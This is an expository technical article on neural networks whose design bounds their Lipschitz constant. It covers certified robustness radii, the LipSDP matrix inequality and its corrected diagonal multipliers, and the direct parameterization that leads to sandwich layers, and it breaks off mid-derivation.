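# Sandwich layers: neural networks built to satisfy a Lipschitz matrix inequality

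## Lipschitz bounds and certified predictions

A sandwich layer is a neural network layer that limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The designer sets the limit before training, and a network built from these layers stays within it whatever values the parameters take. Wang and Manchester (2023) introduced the layer in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* and derived it from a matrix inequality that certifies such limits for whole networks.

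Ordinary training offers no guarantee of this kind. A classifier may recognise a photograph and then change its answer after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues, surveys a decade of networks whose design prevents small alterations from changing the answer. The main tool is an inequality that Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down, in a slightly more general form, in an 1864 study of Fourier series.

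### The Lipschitz constant of a network

A feedforward network turns an input vector x into an output vector y in steps. Each step multiplies by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple function σ, the activation, to every number separately. With L such steps and a last one that has no activation, the network is

z₀ = x,  zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖzₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, L − 1,  y = W_L z_L + b_L.

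Wang and Manchester assume only that the activation σ is slope-restricted, meaning that its slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. ReLU, a very common activation, meets this condition because it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so its graph has slope 0 on one side and slope 1 on the other. Tanh and the sigmoid also qualify. The sigmoid's steepest slope is only ¼, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects an earlier paper that gave it as 1.

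A function f has Lipschitz bound γ if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ γ ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The output never moves more than γ times as far as the input. The smallest γ for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant of f. Any larger number is still a valid bound, just a less useful one.

The Lipschitz constant of a single linear step x ↦ Wx + b is the greatest factor by which W stretches any vector, because the bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted. This factor is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm and written ‖W‖. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and ½ has spectral norm 3. An orthogonal matrix, which is a square matrix with WᵀW = I, has spectral norm 1 because it preserves the length of every vector, since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖².

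### From a bound to a certificate

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Suppose class i leads at the input x, and someone adds a perturbation δ. Write v for the resulting change in the vector of scores, so that a Lipschitz bound γ gives ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖δ‖. The lead of class i over a rival j then changes by vᵢ − vⱼ, and

|vᵢ − vⱼ| ≤ √2 · √(vᵢ² + vⱼ²) ≤ √2 ‖v‖ ≤ √2 γ‖δ‖.

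The √2 enters at the first inequality. With a fixed budget of change, the most damaging thing to do is to lower the leader and raise the rival by equal amounts, ‖v‖/√2 each. Class i therefore stays ahead of j as long as √2 γ‖δ‖ is smaller than its lead. The runner-up has the smallest gap to close, so it decides the matter:

certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 γ).

No perturbation shorter than this radius can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The difference in the numerator is called the margin.

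If a network with γ = 1 has top two scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the margin is 0.2 and the radius is 0.2/√2, or about 0.1414. This is just enough to cover 36/255 (about 0.1412), a common radius in tests on images. Image files store each colour value in 255 steps, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of length 36/255 could move one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour picture, it would move each value by about 0.65 of a step. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) used this radius in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) still reports results at 36/255, as well as at 72/255, 108/255 and 255/255.

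Doubling all of a network's scores does not increase its certified radius, because it doubles both the margin and the Lipschitz constant. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, a common way of adjusting a classifier's confidence by dividing all its scores by one number. The radius depends only on the margin relative to γ, which is one reason much of the field fixes γ = 1.

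Brau and colleagues show that a large raw margin does not guarantee robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. On the same image, a network with Lipschitz bound 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

Even with a known bound, the network must be trained to produce decent margins. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 cγ to every score except that of the true class, where c is the radius they want, so the true class has to win by at least that much. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, their method lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.31% to 96.38% compared with a network trained with ordinary weight decay, but raised accuracy under a strong attack of size 0.5 from 20.98% to 55.11%. If c is extremely large, the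 best the network can do is ignore its input and compute a constant function, which is perfectly stable but useless.

### Certified and empirical accuracy

The certificate establishes that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that if a network is confidently wrong at x and the prediction is certified, the network is wrong throughout a neighbourhood of x. Certified accuracy therefore counts a test input only if the network classifies it correctly and the certified radius is at least the chosen size.

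Empirical robust accuracy comes from the opposite direction. Here an attack algorithm searches for a harmful perturbation within the same radius, and the score is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly. A failed search proves nothing, because a better attack might have succeeded. Empirical accuracy can therefore only overstate the truth, while certified accuracy can only understate it. Chiron and colleagues write the relation as a chain:

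certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Li and colleagues report lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of their larger CIFAR-10 network, which classified 72.16% of unaltered test images correctly. At radius 36/255, the certificate covered 58.26% of images, and 64.12% survived the stronger of two gradient-based attacks on the full test set. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which leaves the robustness of about 6% of the images unknown.

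The upper end is less trustworthy. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that many defences accepted at a leading 2018 machine-learning conference were broken by new attacks soon after the acceptances were announced. New attacks cannot invalidate a correct certificate, but the software that computes it can be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe a check by Tobler and colleagues of one published certifier. Its flaws allowed it to certify a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, even though attacks found adversarial examples within the certified radius. The power method, the usual quick routine for estimating a spectral norm, can introduce a subtler error. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes γ too small and the certified radius too large.

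Other methods also produce certificates. Exact verification checks the network with a constraint solver, and for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. A Lipschitz certificate needs a single ordinary run of the network if γ is known.

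### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a two-layer ReLU network, which has two weight matrices with a single row of activations between them. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the constant for all such networks in time polynomial in their size.

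The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute even for networks that only add up ReLU units, f(x) = Σ ReLU(aᵣᵀx), with every output weight equal to 1. For these networks, the constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of the aᵣ, and n units give 2ⁿ selections to compare. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved that deciding whether the constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. Faster methods are practical for inputs with two or three coordinates, but their running time grows roughly like n raised to the number of coordinates, which makes them impractical for images with thousands of coordinates.

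For networks with one more layer, it is NP-hard to approximate the constant within any factor, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Some networks have a constant of exactly zero, and even a crude multiplicative estimate would have to distinguish these from the rest. Any bound that a computer can find quickly must therefore be very loose for some networks, which is a good argument for choosing the bound first and building networks to satisfy it.

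The simplest quick bound comes from composition. If g has bound γ₁ and f has bound γ₂, then

‖g(f(x₁)) − g(f(x₂))‖ ≤ γ₁‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ γ₁γ₂‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of composed functions gives a Lipschitz bound for their composition. A slope-restricted activation has bound 1, so a feedforward network has the bound ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₀‖, called the spectral-norm product. This bound is easy to compute and always valid.

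The product of the spectral norms can also be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose a network has two diagonal weight matrices with a ReLU between them, the first with entries 2 and ½ and the second with entries ½ and 2. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4. But the second matrix undoes the first, so the network computes ReLU(x), and its true constant is 1. Multiplying the norms assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and in real networks the two seldom coincide.

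Scaman and Virmaux measured how much the bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant of trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. For networks this small, a grid search comes close to the true constant.

| Layers | Spectral-norm product | Largest slope found by grid search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

At ten layers the product is more than a thousand times too large, so a certificate based on it would be more than a thousand times too small. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the product was 3.62 × 10⁷.

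These networks were not trained to keep their product small. Training that pushes the bound down can also make it tighter. In a smaller experiment, Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their layer-by-layer bound with the steepest slope they could find. The bound was 39.9 times that slope in an ordinary network and 1.42 times after their margin training, while the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

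### Writing a bound as a matrix inequality

The spectral-norm product bounds each layer separately. The LipSDP condition of Fazlyab and colleagues (2019) is a tighter certificate that treats all the layers together. It constrains one large symmetric matrix, and two ideas from linear algebra are enough to understand it.

A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. An upper bound γ on the spectral norm of W is a condition of this type, because ‖Wv‖² ≤ γ²‖v‖² for all v is equivalent to γ²I − WᵀW ⪰ 0. This condition is awkward to combine with others because WᵀW is quadratic in the weights.

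The Schur complement removes the square. Let M consist of four blocks, with A and B in the top row and Bᵀ and D in the bottom row, and let D be positive definite (vᵀDv > 0 for every nonzero v). Then M ⪰ 0 exactly when

A − BD⁻¹Bᵀ ⪰ 0,

and the matrix on the left is the Schur complement of D in M. To see why, split a vector into parts u and v and write out the quadratic form, uᵀAu + 2uᵀBv + vᵀDv. For fixed u, the choice of v that makes this smallest is v = −D⁻¹Bᵀu, and the smallest value is uᵀ(A − BD⁻¹Bᵀ)u. The whole form is never negative precisely when this minimum is never negative.

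With A = D = γI and B = Wᵀ, where γ > 0, the Schur complement is γI − WᵀW/γ, so the block matrix with rows (γI, Wᵀ) and (W, γI) is positive semidefinite exactly when ‖W‖ ≤ γ. The weights now appear only to the first power. A condition like this, which requires a symmetric matrix that is linear in the unknowns to be positive semidefinite, is called a linear matrix inequality.

### Imposing a bound during training

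The oldest approach adds to the training objective a penalty that grows as the weights move further from a target. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, penalise the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which pulls each weight matrix W towards orthogonality. Because the penalty competes with the classification loss, the weights usually end up near the target without reaching it. Li and colleagues note that such methods have had much practical success but give no guarantee about the Lipschitz constant.

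Projection enforces the limit exactly by moving the weights back into the permitted set after each training step. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) treats training as a constrained optimisation problem for projected gradient methods. If the constraint is ‖W‖ ≤ 1, it is enough to divide W by its spectral norm whenever that norm exceeds 1. Even so, Li and colleagues got better results by rescaling inside the network's computation than by correcting the weights after each update. The correction takes far more computation for a matrix inequality that spans a whole network. Wang and Manchester report that projections, and the related barrier terms that keep the weights away from the edge of the permitted set, become a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. Brau and colleagues describe a related method, manifold optimisation,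 in which every optimizer step stays on the curved surface of orthogonal matrices.

Direct parameterization avoids the correction. The optimizer works on free parameters θ, which may take any real values, and a differentiable map turns θ into weights that always satisfy the constraint. For example, one can keep a number positive by training d and using eᵈ, or keep a matrix's norm at 1 by training any nonzero V and using W = V/‖V‖. Standard gradient descent then runs unchanged. Each training step takes longer because it has to evaluate the map and differentiate through it. In many designs, though, one can compute the weights once after training and store them, so that the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

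A parameterization is complete if it can produce every set of weights that the constraint permits. The map V/‖V‖ satisfies the constraint ‖W‖ ≤ 1 but is not complete, because its output always has spectral norm exactly 1, so it can never produce a matrix of norm ½. Wang and Manchester's parameterization is complete for the LipSDP condition, meaning that a network satisfies the condition if and only if some choice of their free parameters produces it.

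## The matrix inequality that certifies a whole network

The LipSDP condition combines one simple inequality for each neuron into a bound on the whole network. It works entirely with differences between two runs of the network on different inputs. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs, Δzₖ the difference between the two versions of hidden layer k, and Δy the difference between the outputs. The biases cancel, so with Δz₀ = Δx, the signals that enter the activations of layer k + 1 differ by Δvₖ = WₖΔzₖ, and the outputs differ by Δy = W_LΔz_L.

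*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that a Lipschitz bound is a quadratic inequality, ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ²‖Δx‖², where Δx is the difference between two inputs and Δy is the difference between their outputs. Slope-restricted activations also obey quadratic inequalities, so one can try to deduce the Lipschitz bound from those. Control engineers use the same technique to prove that a feedback loop with a nonlinear component is stable.

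### One inequality per neuron

Take a single neuron whose input changes by Δv and whose output changes by Δz. Slope restriction means that Δz = sΔv for some s between 0 and 1, and therefore

Δz(Δv − Δz) = s(1 − s)Δv² ≥ 0.

The incremental quadratic constraint is Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0, where Δv is the change in an activation's input and Δz is the change in its output. If the input of a ReLU goes from −1 to 3, for example, then Δv = 4 and Δz = 3, and the product is 3 · 1 = 3.

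The constraint is stronger than a Lipschitz bound of 1 on the activation, which would also allow slopes down to −1. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the gain with the function σ(ax) − σ(cx), where a > c > 0. If the slopes of σ may lie between −1 and 1, the best available bound is a + c. If they lie between 0 and 1, the first term has a slope between 0 and a and the second has a slope between −c and 0, so the bound falls to a.

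Now give every neuron i a positive weight λᵢ of its own, and add up the constraints over the whole network:

S = 2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

The factor 2 is for convenience. The weights λᵢ are the multipliers, and they form the diagonal of the matrix Λ. Its block Λₖ holds the multipliers of the neurons in layer k + 1, which Wₖ feeds. Any positive multipliers give a true inequality, and the freedom to choose them is important.

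### Assembling the matrix

Divided by γ, the Lipschitz bound reads γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖²/γ ≥ 0. The LipSDP condition asks for something stronger, namely that

γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖²/γ ≥ S

for all vectors Δx, Δz₁, …, Δz_L, including combinations that no pair of inputs could produce. After the substitutions Δvₖ = WₖΔzₖ and Δy = W_LΔz_L, both sides are quadratic in these vectors, so the requirement is that a certain symmetric matrix be positive semidefinite. That matrix contains the product W_LᵀW_L/γ. The Schur complement removes the product at the price of one more block row and column. For a network with two hidden layers the result is

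```
      [  γI      −W₀ᵀΛ₀     0        0   ]
H  =  [ −Λ₀W₀     2Λ₀     −W₁ᵀΛ₁     0   ]
      [  0       −Λ₁W₁     2Λ₁     −W₂ᵀ  ]
      [  0         0       −W₂      γI   ]
```

and the LipSDP condition is H ⪰ 0. Further hidden layers extend the same pattern down the diagonal. Each layer touches only its neighbours, so all the nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal or directly beside it, a shape known as block-tridiagonal.

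To prove that H ⪰ 0 implies the bound γ, take any two inputs, stack the resulting differences into the vector (Δx, Δz₁, …, Δz_L, Δy/γ), and multiply H by it from both sides. The last block row contributes −2‖Δy‖²/γ + ‖Δy‖²/γ, which is −‖Δy‖²/γ. The hidden layers contribute 2ΔzᵀΛ(Δz − Δv), where Δz and Δv now stand for the differences at all the neurons together, and this is exactly −S. The total is

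γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖²/γ − S ≥ 0.

Since S ≥ 0, it follows that γ‖Δx‖² ≥ ‖Δy‖²/γ, or ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖. (The proof that Wang and Manchester print has the wrong sign on one term in an intermediate line, but the conclusion stands.)

One suitable Λ is enough to prove the bound. To find the best bound this method can give, a solver searches over γ and Λ together for the smallest γ.

### Small networks worked by hand

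With a single hidden layer the condition shrinks to something one can check on paper. Taking the Schur complement of the two outer blocks γI leaves

2Λ − (ΛW₀W₀ᵀΛ + W₁ᵀW₁)/γ ⪰ 0.

The absolute value can be written as the network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where W₀ is the column (1, −1) and W₁ is the row (1, 1). Both have spectral norm √2, so the spectral-norm product is 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant of 1. In the matrix condition, W₀W₀ᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and W₁ᵀW₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so their sum is 2I. With Λ = I, the condition becomes (2 − 2/γ)I ⪰ 0, which holds for γ ≥ 1. The LMI therefore certifies the true constant.

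If the two neurons have slopes s₁ and s₂, the network has slope s₁ − s₂. Both slopes are between 0 and 1, so their difference is between −1 and 1.

The choice Λ = I happened to work above, but it can give a loose bound for other networks. The network from the previous section has weight matrices diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), whose spectral-norm product is 4, and its true Lipschitz constant is 1. With Λ = I the two squared terms add up to 4.25 I, so the LMI certifies only 2.125. With Λ = diag(¼, 4) they add up to diag(½, 8), which is 2Λ, and the certified bound is 1. The multipliers compensate for the uneven scaling of the two neurons, since the first has large incoming and small outgoing weights and the second has the reverse.

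Changing one sign in the absolute-value network makes the certificate loose. The result is the identity, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has the same W₀, W₁ = (1, −1), and a true constant of 1. W₁ᵀW₁ now equals W₀W₀ᵀ, so the off-diagonal entries add instead of canceling, and the sum has eigenvalues 0 and 4. With Λ = I, the condition holds only for γ ≥ 2, which is no better than the spectral-norm product.

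No other Λ gives a tighter bound. The slope of this network is s₁ + s₂, which is always 1 because one ReLU is off when the other is on. But the LMI allows each slope to vary independently over [0, 1], so its bound must cover a sum of 2. Adding a bias of 1 to each neuron gives ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which equals 2x for x between −1 and 1 and therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The weight matrices are unchanged and H contains no biases, so any bound it certifies must hold for both networks and cannot be below 2. Kuang and colleagues prove that this looseness can grow in proportion to the width of a layer.

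Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the true Lipschitz constant within a factor of 22/21, even for deep ReLU networks with a single input, according to *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026). The proof uses MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-part logical clauses as possible. Each assignment of true and false gets its own interval on the input line, where the network's steepest slope is proportional to the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. The steepest slope overall, which is the Lipschitz constant, therefore gives the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied.

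### The multiplier error

The original LipSDP paper promised tighter bounds than the ones above. Fazlyab and colleagues described three versions of the certificate that trade accuracy for speed, and the most accurate used multipliers that were not diagonal. These had extra terms coupling pairs of neurons, each with its own nonnegative weight. Since all neurons apply the same function σ, the idea was that one could compare neuron i with neuron j as well as with itself. In the notation used here, the coupled multipliers require

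(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ)((Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ) − (Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ)) ≥ 0.

This is false. Pauli, Koch and colleagues gave a counterexample with two ReLU neurons in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020). The first neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The second neuron's input rises from 0 to 1, so its output rises by 1. The difference between the input changes is ½ and the difference between the output changes is −1, so the left-hand side is (−1)(½ + 1) = −1.5. The paper includes a factor of 2 in the constraint and gives the value as −2 instead of the correct −3, but both are negative.

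They also built a network on which the faulty certificate fails outright:

f(x) = tanh(1 − x) − tanh(−1 − x) − ½.

Between −π/2 and π/2 this function follows the cosine to within 0.0843, and its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. Both hidden neurons have input weight −1, so a change in x changes their inputs equally and Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0. The false inequality then becomes −(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0, which implies Δz₁ = Δz₂. The output is the difference of the two neurons plus a constant, so it would never change. The certificate therefore holds for any positive γ, however small.

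In *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) explained where the proof went wrong. Control theorists had developed the coupled multipliers for systems in which the same nonlinear function appears several times. The neurons of a network share σ, but the certificate constrains the increment σ(v + Δv) − σ(v). As a function of Δv, this increment depends on the starting point v, which generally differs from neuron to neuron. In the tanh example, the two biases put the neurons at different points on the same curve.

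The correction restricts Λ to diagonal matrices, with one free multiplier per neuron, or one per layer in a version that takes less computation but gives a looser bound. In their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues still state the program over the larger set of multipliers from the refuted 2019 lemma. A bound computed that way can be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant.

### Why checking is easier than designing

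When the weights are fixed, every entry of H is linear in γ and Λ. If two pairs (γ, Λ) satisfy H ⪰ 0, so does their average, because an average of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. Finding the smallest γ is therefore a semidefinite program, which is convex, so every local optimum is global. For a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, the program has 1,001 unknowns. Wang and Manchester say this approach is practical for moderately sized networks, with fewer than 10,000 neurons in the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues.

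During training, both Λ and the weights are unknown, and H contains their products ΛₖWₖ. The set of weights that some Λ certifies is not convex. The smallest example has one hidden neuron, y = w₁σ(w₀x), for which the condition with γ = 1 reduces to |w₀w₁| ≤ 1. The pairs (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both satisfy this, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), does not, because its product is about 4.5.

H becomes linear again if the unknowns are the products Ŵₖ = ΛₖWₖ, together with Λ and the final weight matrix W_L. The set of solutions to the matrix inequality is then convex. In the small example, the first network has λ = 1/16 and ŵ₀ = ¼, and the second has λ = 16 and ŵ₀ = 4. Averaging the two networks in these coordinates gives λ ≈ 8.03, ŵ₀ = 2.125 and w₁ = 2.125. Dividing ŵ₀ by λ recovers w₀ ≈ 0.265, so the product w₀w₁ is about 0.56, which is well within the limit.

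The new set is convex, but it still has a boundary, and ordinary gradient descent will walk straight across it.

### Training inside the constraint

Pauli and colleagues kept the network within the set that satisfies the matrix inequality by repeatedly solving a semidefinite program during training. They fixed Λ in advance, for instance by taking it from the certificate of a network trained in the ordinary way. This makes H linear in the weights but makes the bound somewhat looser. Their algorithm maintains two copies of the weights. Gradient descent improves the first copy on the training data, a semidefinite program moves the second to a nearby point that satisfies the matrix inequality, and a penalty that accumulates from round to round pulls the two together. When the designer prescribes a bound, the guarantee applies to the second copy, which satisfies the bound after every round.

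In their experiments they used the variant that penalises the certified bound instead of fixing it, and compared it with L2 regularisation, the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights. The first task had two-dimensional inputs and three classes, and the network had two hidden layers of ten neurons. The second task was MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The network for that task had a single hidden layer of 50 neurons.

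| Task | Training method | Test accuracy | Certified bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D points | Ordinary | 88.66% | 242 | 12.6 s |
| 2D points | L2 penalty | 86.10% | 69.5 | 16.9 s |
| 2D points | Lipschitz penalty | 90.56% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56.4 s |
| MNIST | L2 penalty | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57.4 s |
| MNIST | Lipschitz penalty | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

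On MNIST, the method cut the certified bound to less than a tenth of its original value and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about six for the L2 penalty. The certificate worked well as a training tool, but training took 45 times as long as ordinary training, even though the network was tiny by 2020 standards.

The timings also show that the semidefinite programs scale poorly. On the two-dimensional task each program took 0.63 seconds, a small part of a round. On MNIST each took 111 seconds, about 176 times as long, while the gradient-descent part of a round became only nine times slower. Pauli and colleagues note that the computation such solvers need generally grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, and in training the unknowns are the weights. A single weight matrix between two layers of 500 neurons has 250,000 weights, and the cube of that is about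 1.6 × 10¹⁶. This is why projection became impractical near 1,000 neurons, even though checking a finished network of that size is feasible.

Barrier methods avoid the repeated projections by adding a term to the loss, typically −log det H, that grows without limit toward the edge of the permitted set. But every optimizer step then requires the gradient of this term, which involves the inverse of H, a matrix with a row for every neuron, input and output. The steps must also be short enough to stay inside the permitted set.

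The convex formulation of Pauli and colleagues also requires the lower limit on the slopes to be 0. When the inputs stay within a known range, some neurons may have a narrower range of slopes, say from 0.3 to 1, and using it would tighten the bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this restriction with a loop transformation, a standard device in control theory. The method propagates the input range through the network to find slope limits for each neuron, then rewrites the network in new coordinates where the limits are symmetric around zero and the condition is convex.

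### Faster solvers and tighter bounds

Certifying a trained network takes much less computation than it did in 2019, mostly because researchers have learned to exploit the many zeros in H. In 2022, Xue and colleagues used chordal decomposition, which relies on the fact that a block-tridiagonal matrix like H is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite matrices, each covering just two neighbouring layers. They could therefore replace one large semidefinite program with many small linked ones, with no loss of accuracy.

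One can also go through the layers in order. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, treat a network as a dynamical system in which layer k describes what happens at time k, and solve the certificate by a dynamic programming recursion. ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published the same year, also works layer by layer. The underlying algebra is repeated use of the Schur complement. After dividing the multipliers by γ, so that the calculation can begin before the bound is known, one computes

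X₁ = 2Λ₀ − Λ₀W₀W₀ᵀΛ₀,  Xₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖXₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ.

As long as every Xₖ is positive definite, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_LX_L⁻¹W_Lᵀ is a valid Lipschitz bound. ECLipsE chooses the multipliers Λₖ one layer at a time, solving a small semidefinite program for each. This can loosen the bound, because an early choice may be a poor one for a later layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a review of these solvers, the bounds are in practice nearly as tight as those of the full program, and the memory needed does not grow with depth. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small program with a formula and usually gives looser bounds. The review also covers EP-LipSDP, which recasts the full certificate as an eigenvalue problem and keeps its optimal bound.

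Kuang and colleagues timed ECLipsE on a three-layer ReLU network of width 100, trained on MNIST. The spectral-norm product gave a bound of 26.78, and ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. They expected the original LipSDP program to take several times longer. They also tried rescaling the neurons. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the function a ReLU network computes. Searching for the rescaling with the smallest spectral-norm product gave a bound of 21.94 in 31 seconds. So more than half of ECLipsE's improvement over the original spectral-norm product on this network came from balancing the neurons, as in the diagonal example above, and the rest required the matrix inequality itself.

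Other work changes what the certificate assumes about the activations. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) supplies inequalities for functions such as MaxMin, which sorts the neurons in pairs and so doesn't act on each one separately. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives every neuron its own slope limits, so it can certify a network on a limited region of inputs. This would tighten the bound for the identity network. On positive inputs, the neuron ReLU(x) always has slope 1 and ReLU(−x) always has slope 0, so the certified bound can come as close to 1 as one likes, but it holds only for those inputs.

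Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler aim for tighter global bounds in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*, from October 2026. Kuang and colleagues describe their method as an exponential-time algorithm wrapped around a semidefinite program, intended to reduce some of the looseness in the standard certificate. That running time makes it better suited to checking a trained network than to constraining every step of training.

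## From the matrix inequality to free parameters

Projections and barrier terms keep the weights in the set where H ⪰ 0 during training, either by moving them back when they leave it or by penalizing them near its boundary. Wang and Manchester instead use a map that turns any real parameters into weights satisfying H ⪰ 0, so gradient descent can update the parameters without constraints.

The map starts from a standard fact about squares. For any matrix P,

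vᵀPPᵀv = ‖Pᵀv‖² ≥ 0,

so PPᵀ is positive semidefinite whatever the entries of P are. Conversely, every positive semidefinite matrix equals PPᵀ for some P. This is the matrix version of keeping a number nonnegative by training p and using p².

### Earlier uses of the square

In optimisation this substitution is called the Burer–Monteiro method, after the two researchers who pioneered it for semidefinite programs. It removes the matrix constraint but turns a convex problem into a nonconvex one (Cifuentes, 2019, *On the Burer-Monteiro method for general semidefinite programs*). This is a small drawback for a neural network, because the training loss is nonconvex anyway.

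*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* brought the idea to neural networks in 2020. In an equilibrium network all the neurons sit in one layer that feeds itself, z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), and running the network means solving this equation for z. A unique solution exists if some positive diagonal Λ satisfies 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ≻ 0, where ≻ 0 means positive definite. The construction sets

W = I − Λ⁻¹(GᵀG + εI + S),

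with G a free matrix, ε a small positive constant and S any skew-symmetric matrix, meaning Sᵀ = −S. Substituting this W leaves 2GᵀG + 2εI, which is always positive definite. Two further terms, built from the input and output weights, add a Lipschitz bound γ. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, extended the approach to models that evolve over time, again with a single unconstrained vector of parameters.

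The method works because W may be any square matrix, so every choice of G gives a valid W. A feedforward network fits the same form only if W has the weights W₁, W₂, … just below its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A free G would replace some of those zeros with nonzero entries, connecting layers that should not be connected. Wang and Manchester judge that the earlier parameterizations do not scale to large deep networks, and they build the zeros into the factor P instead.

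### A factor with the right zeros

PPᵀ must have the same structure as H. The nonzero blocks of H lie on the diagonal or directly beside it. The first and last diagonal blocks are γI. Those in between are 2Λₖ, where each Λₖ must be diagonal because a multiplier that couples two neurons can certify a false bound. The blocks beside the diagonal contain the weights and can take any value.

A lower block-bidiagonal P takes care of the first feature. For two hidden layers it is

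```
      [  D₋₁    0     0     0  ]
P  =  [ −V₀     D₀    0     0  ]
      [  0     −V₁    D₁    0  ]
      [  0      0    −V₂    D₂ ]
```

where the numbering starts at −1 so that block k belongs to the neurons that Wₖ feeds. Each block of PPᵀ is the product of one block row of P with another. Rows that are two or more apart have no nonzero column in common, so their product is zero. The remaining blocks are

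diagonal: DₖDₖᵀ + VₖVₖᵀ,  below the diagonal: −VₖDₖ₋₁ᵀ.

If Dₖ and Vₖ were free, the diagonal block DₖDₖᵀ + VₖVₖᵀ would almost always be a full matrix. To make it diagonal, let Ψₖ be a positive diagonal matrix and write Dₖ = √2 ΨₖAₖ and Vₖ = √2 ΨₖBₖ. The block becomes

2Ψₖ(AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ)Ψₖ.

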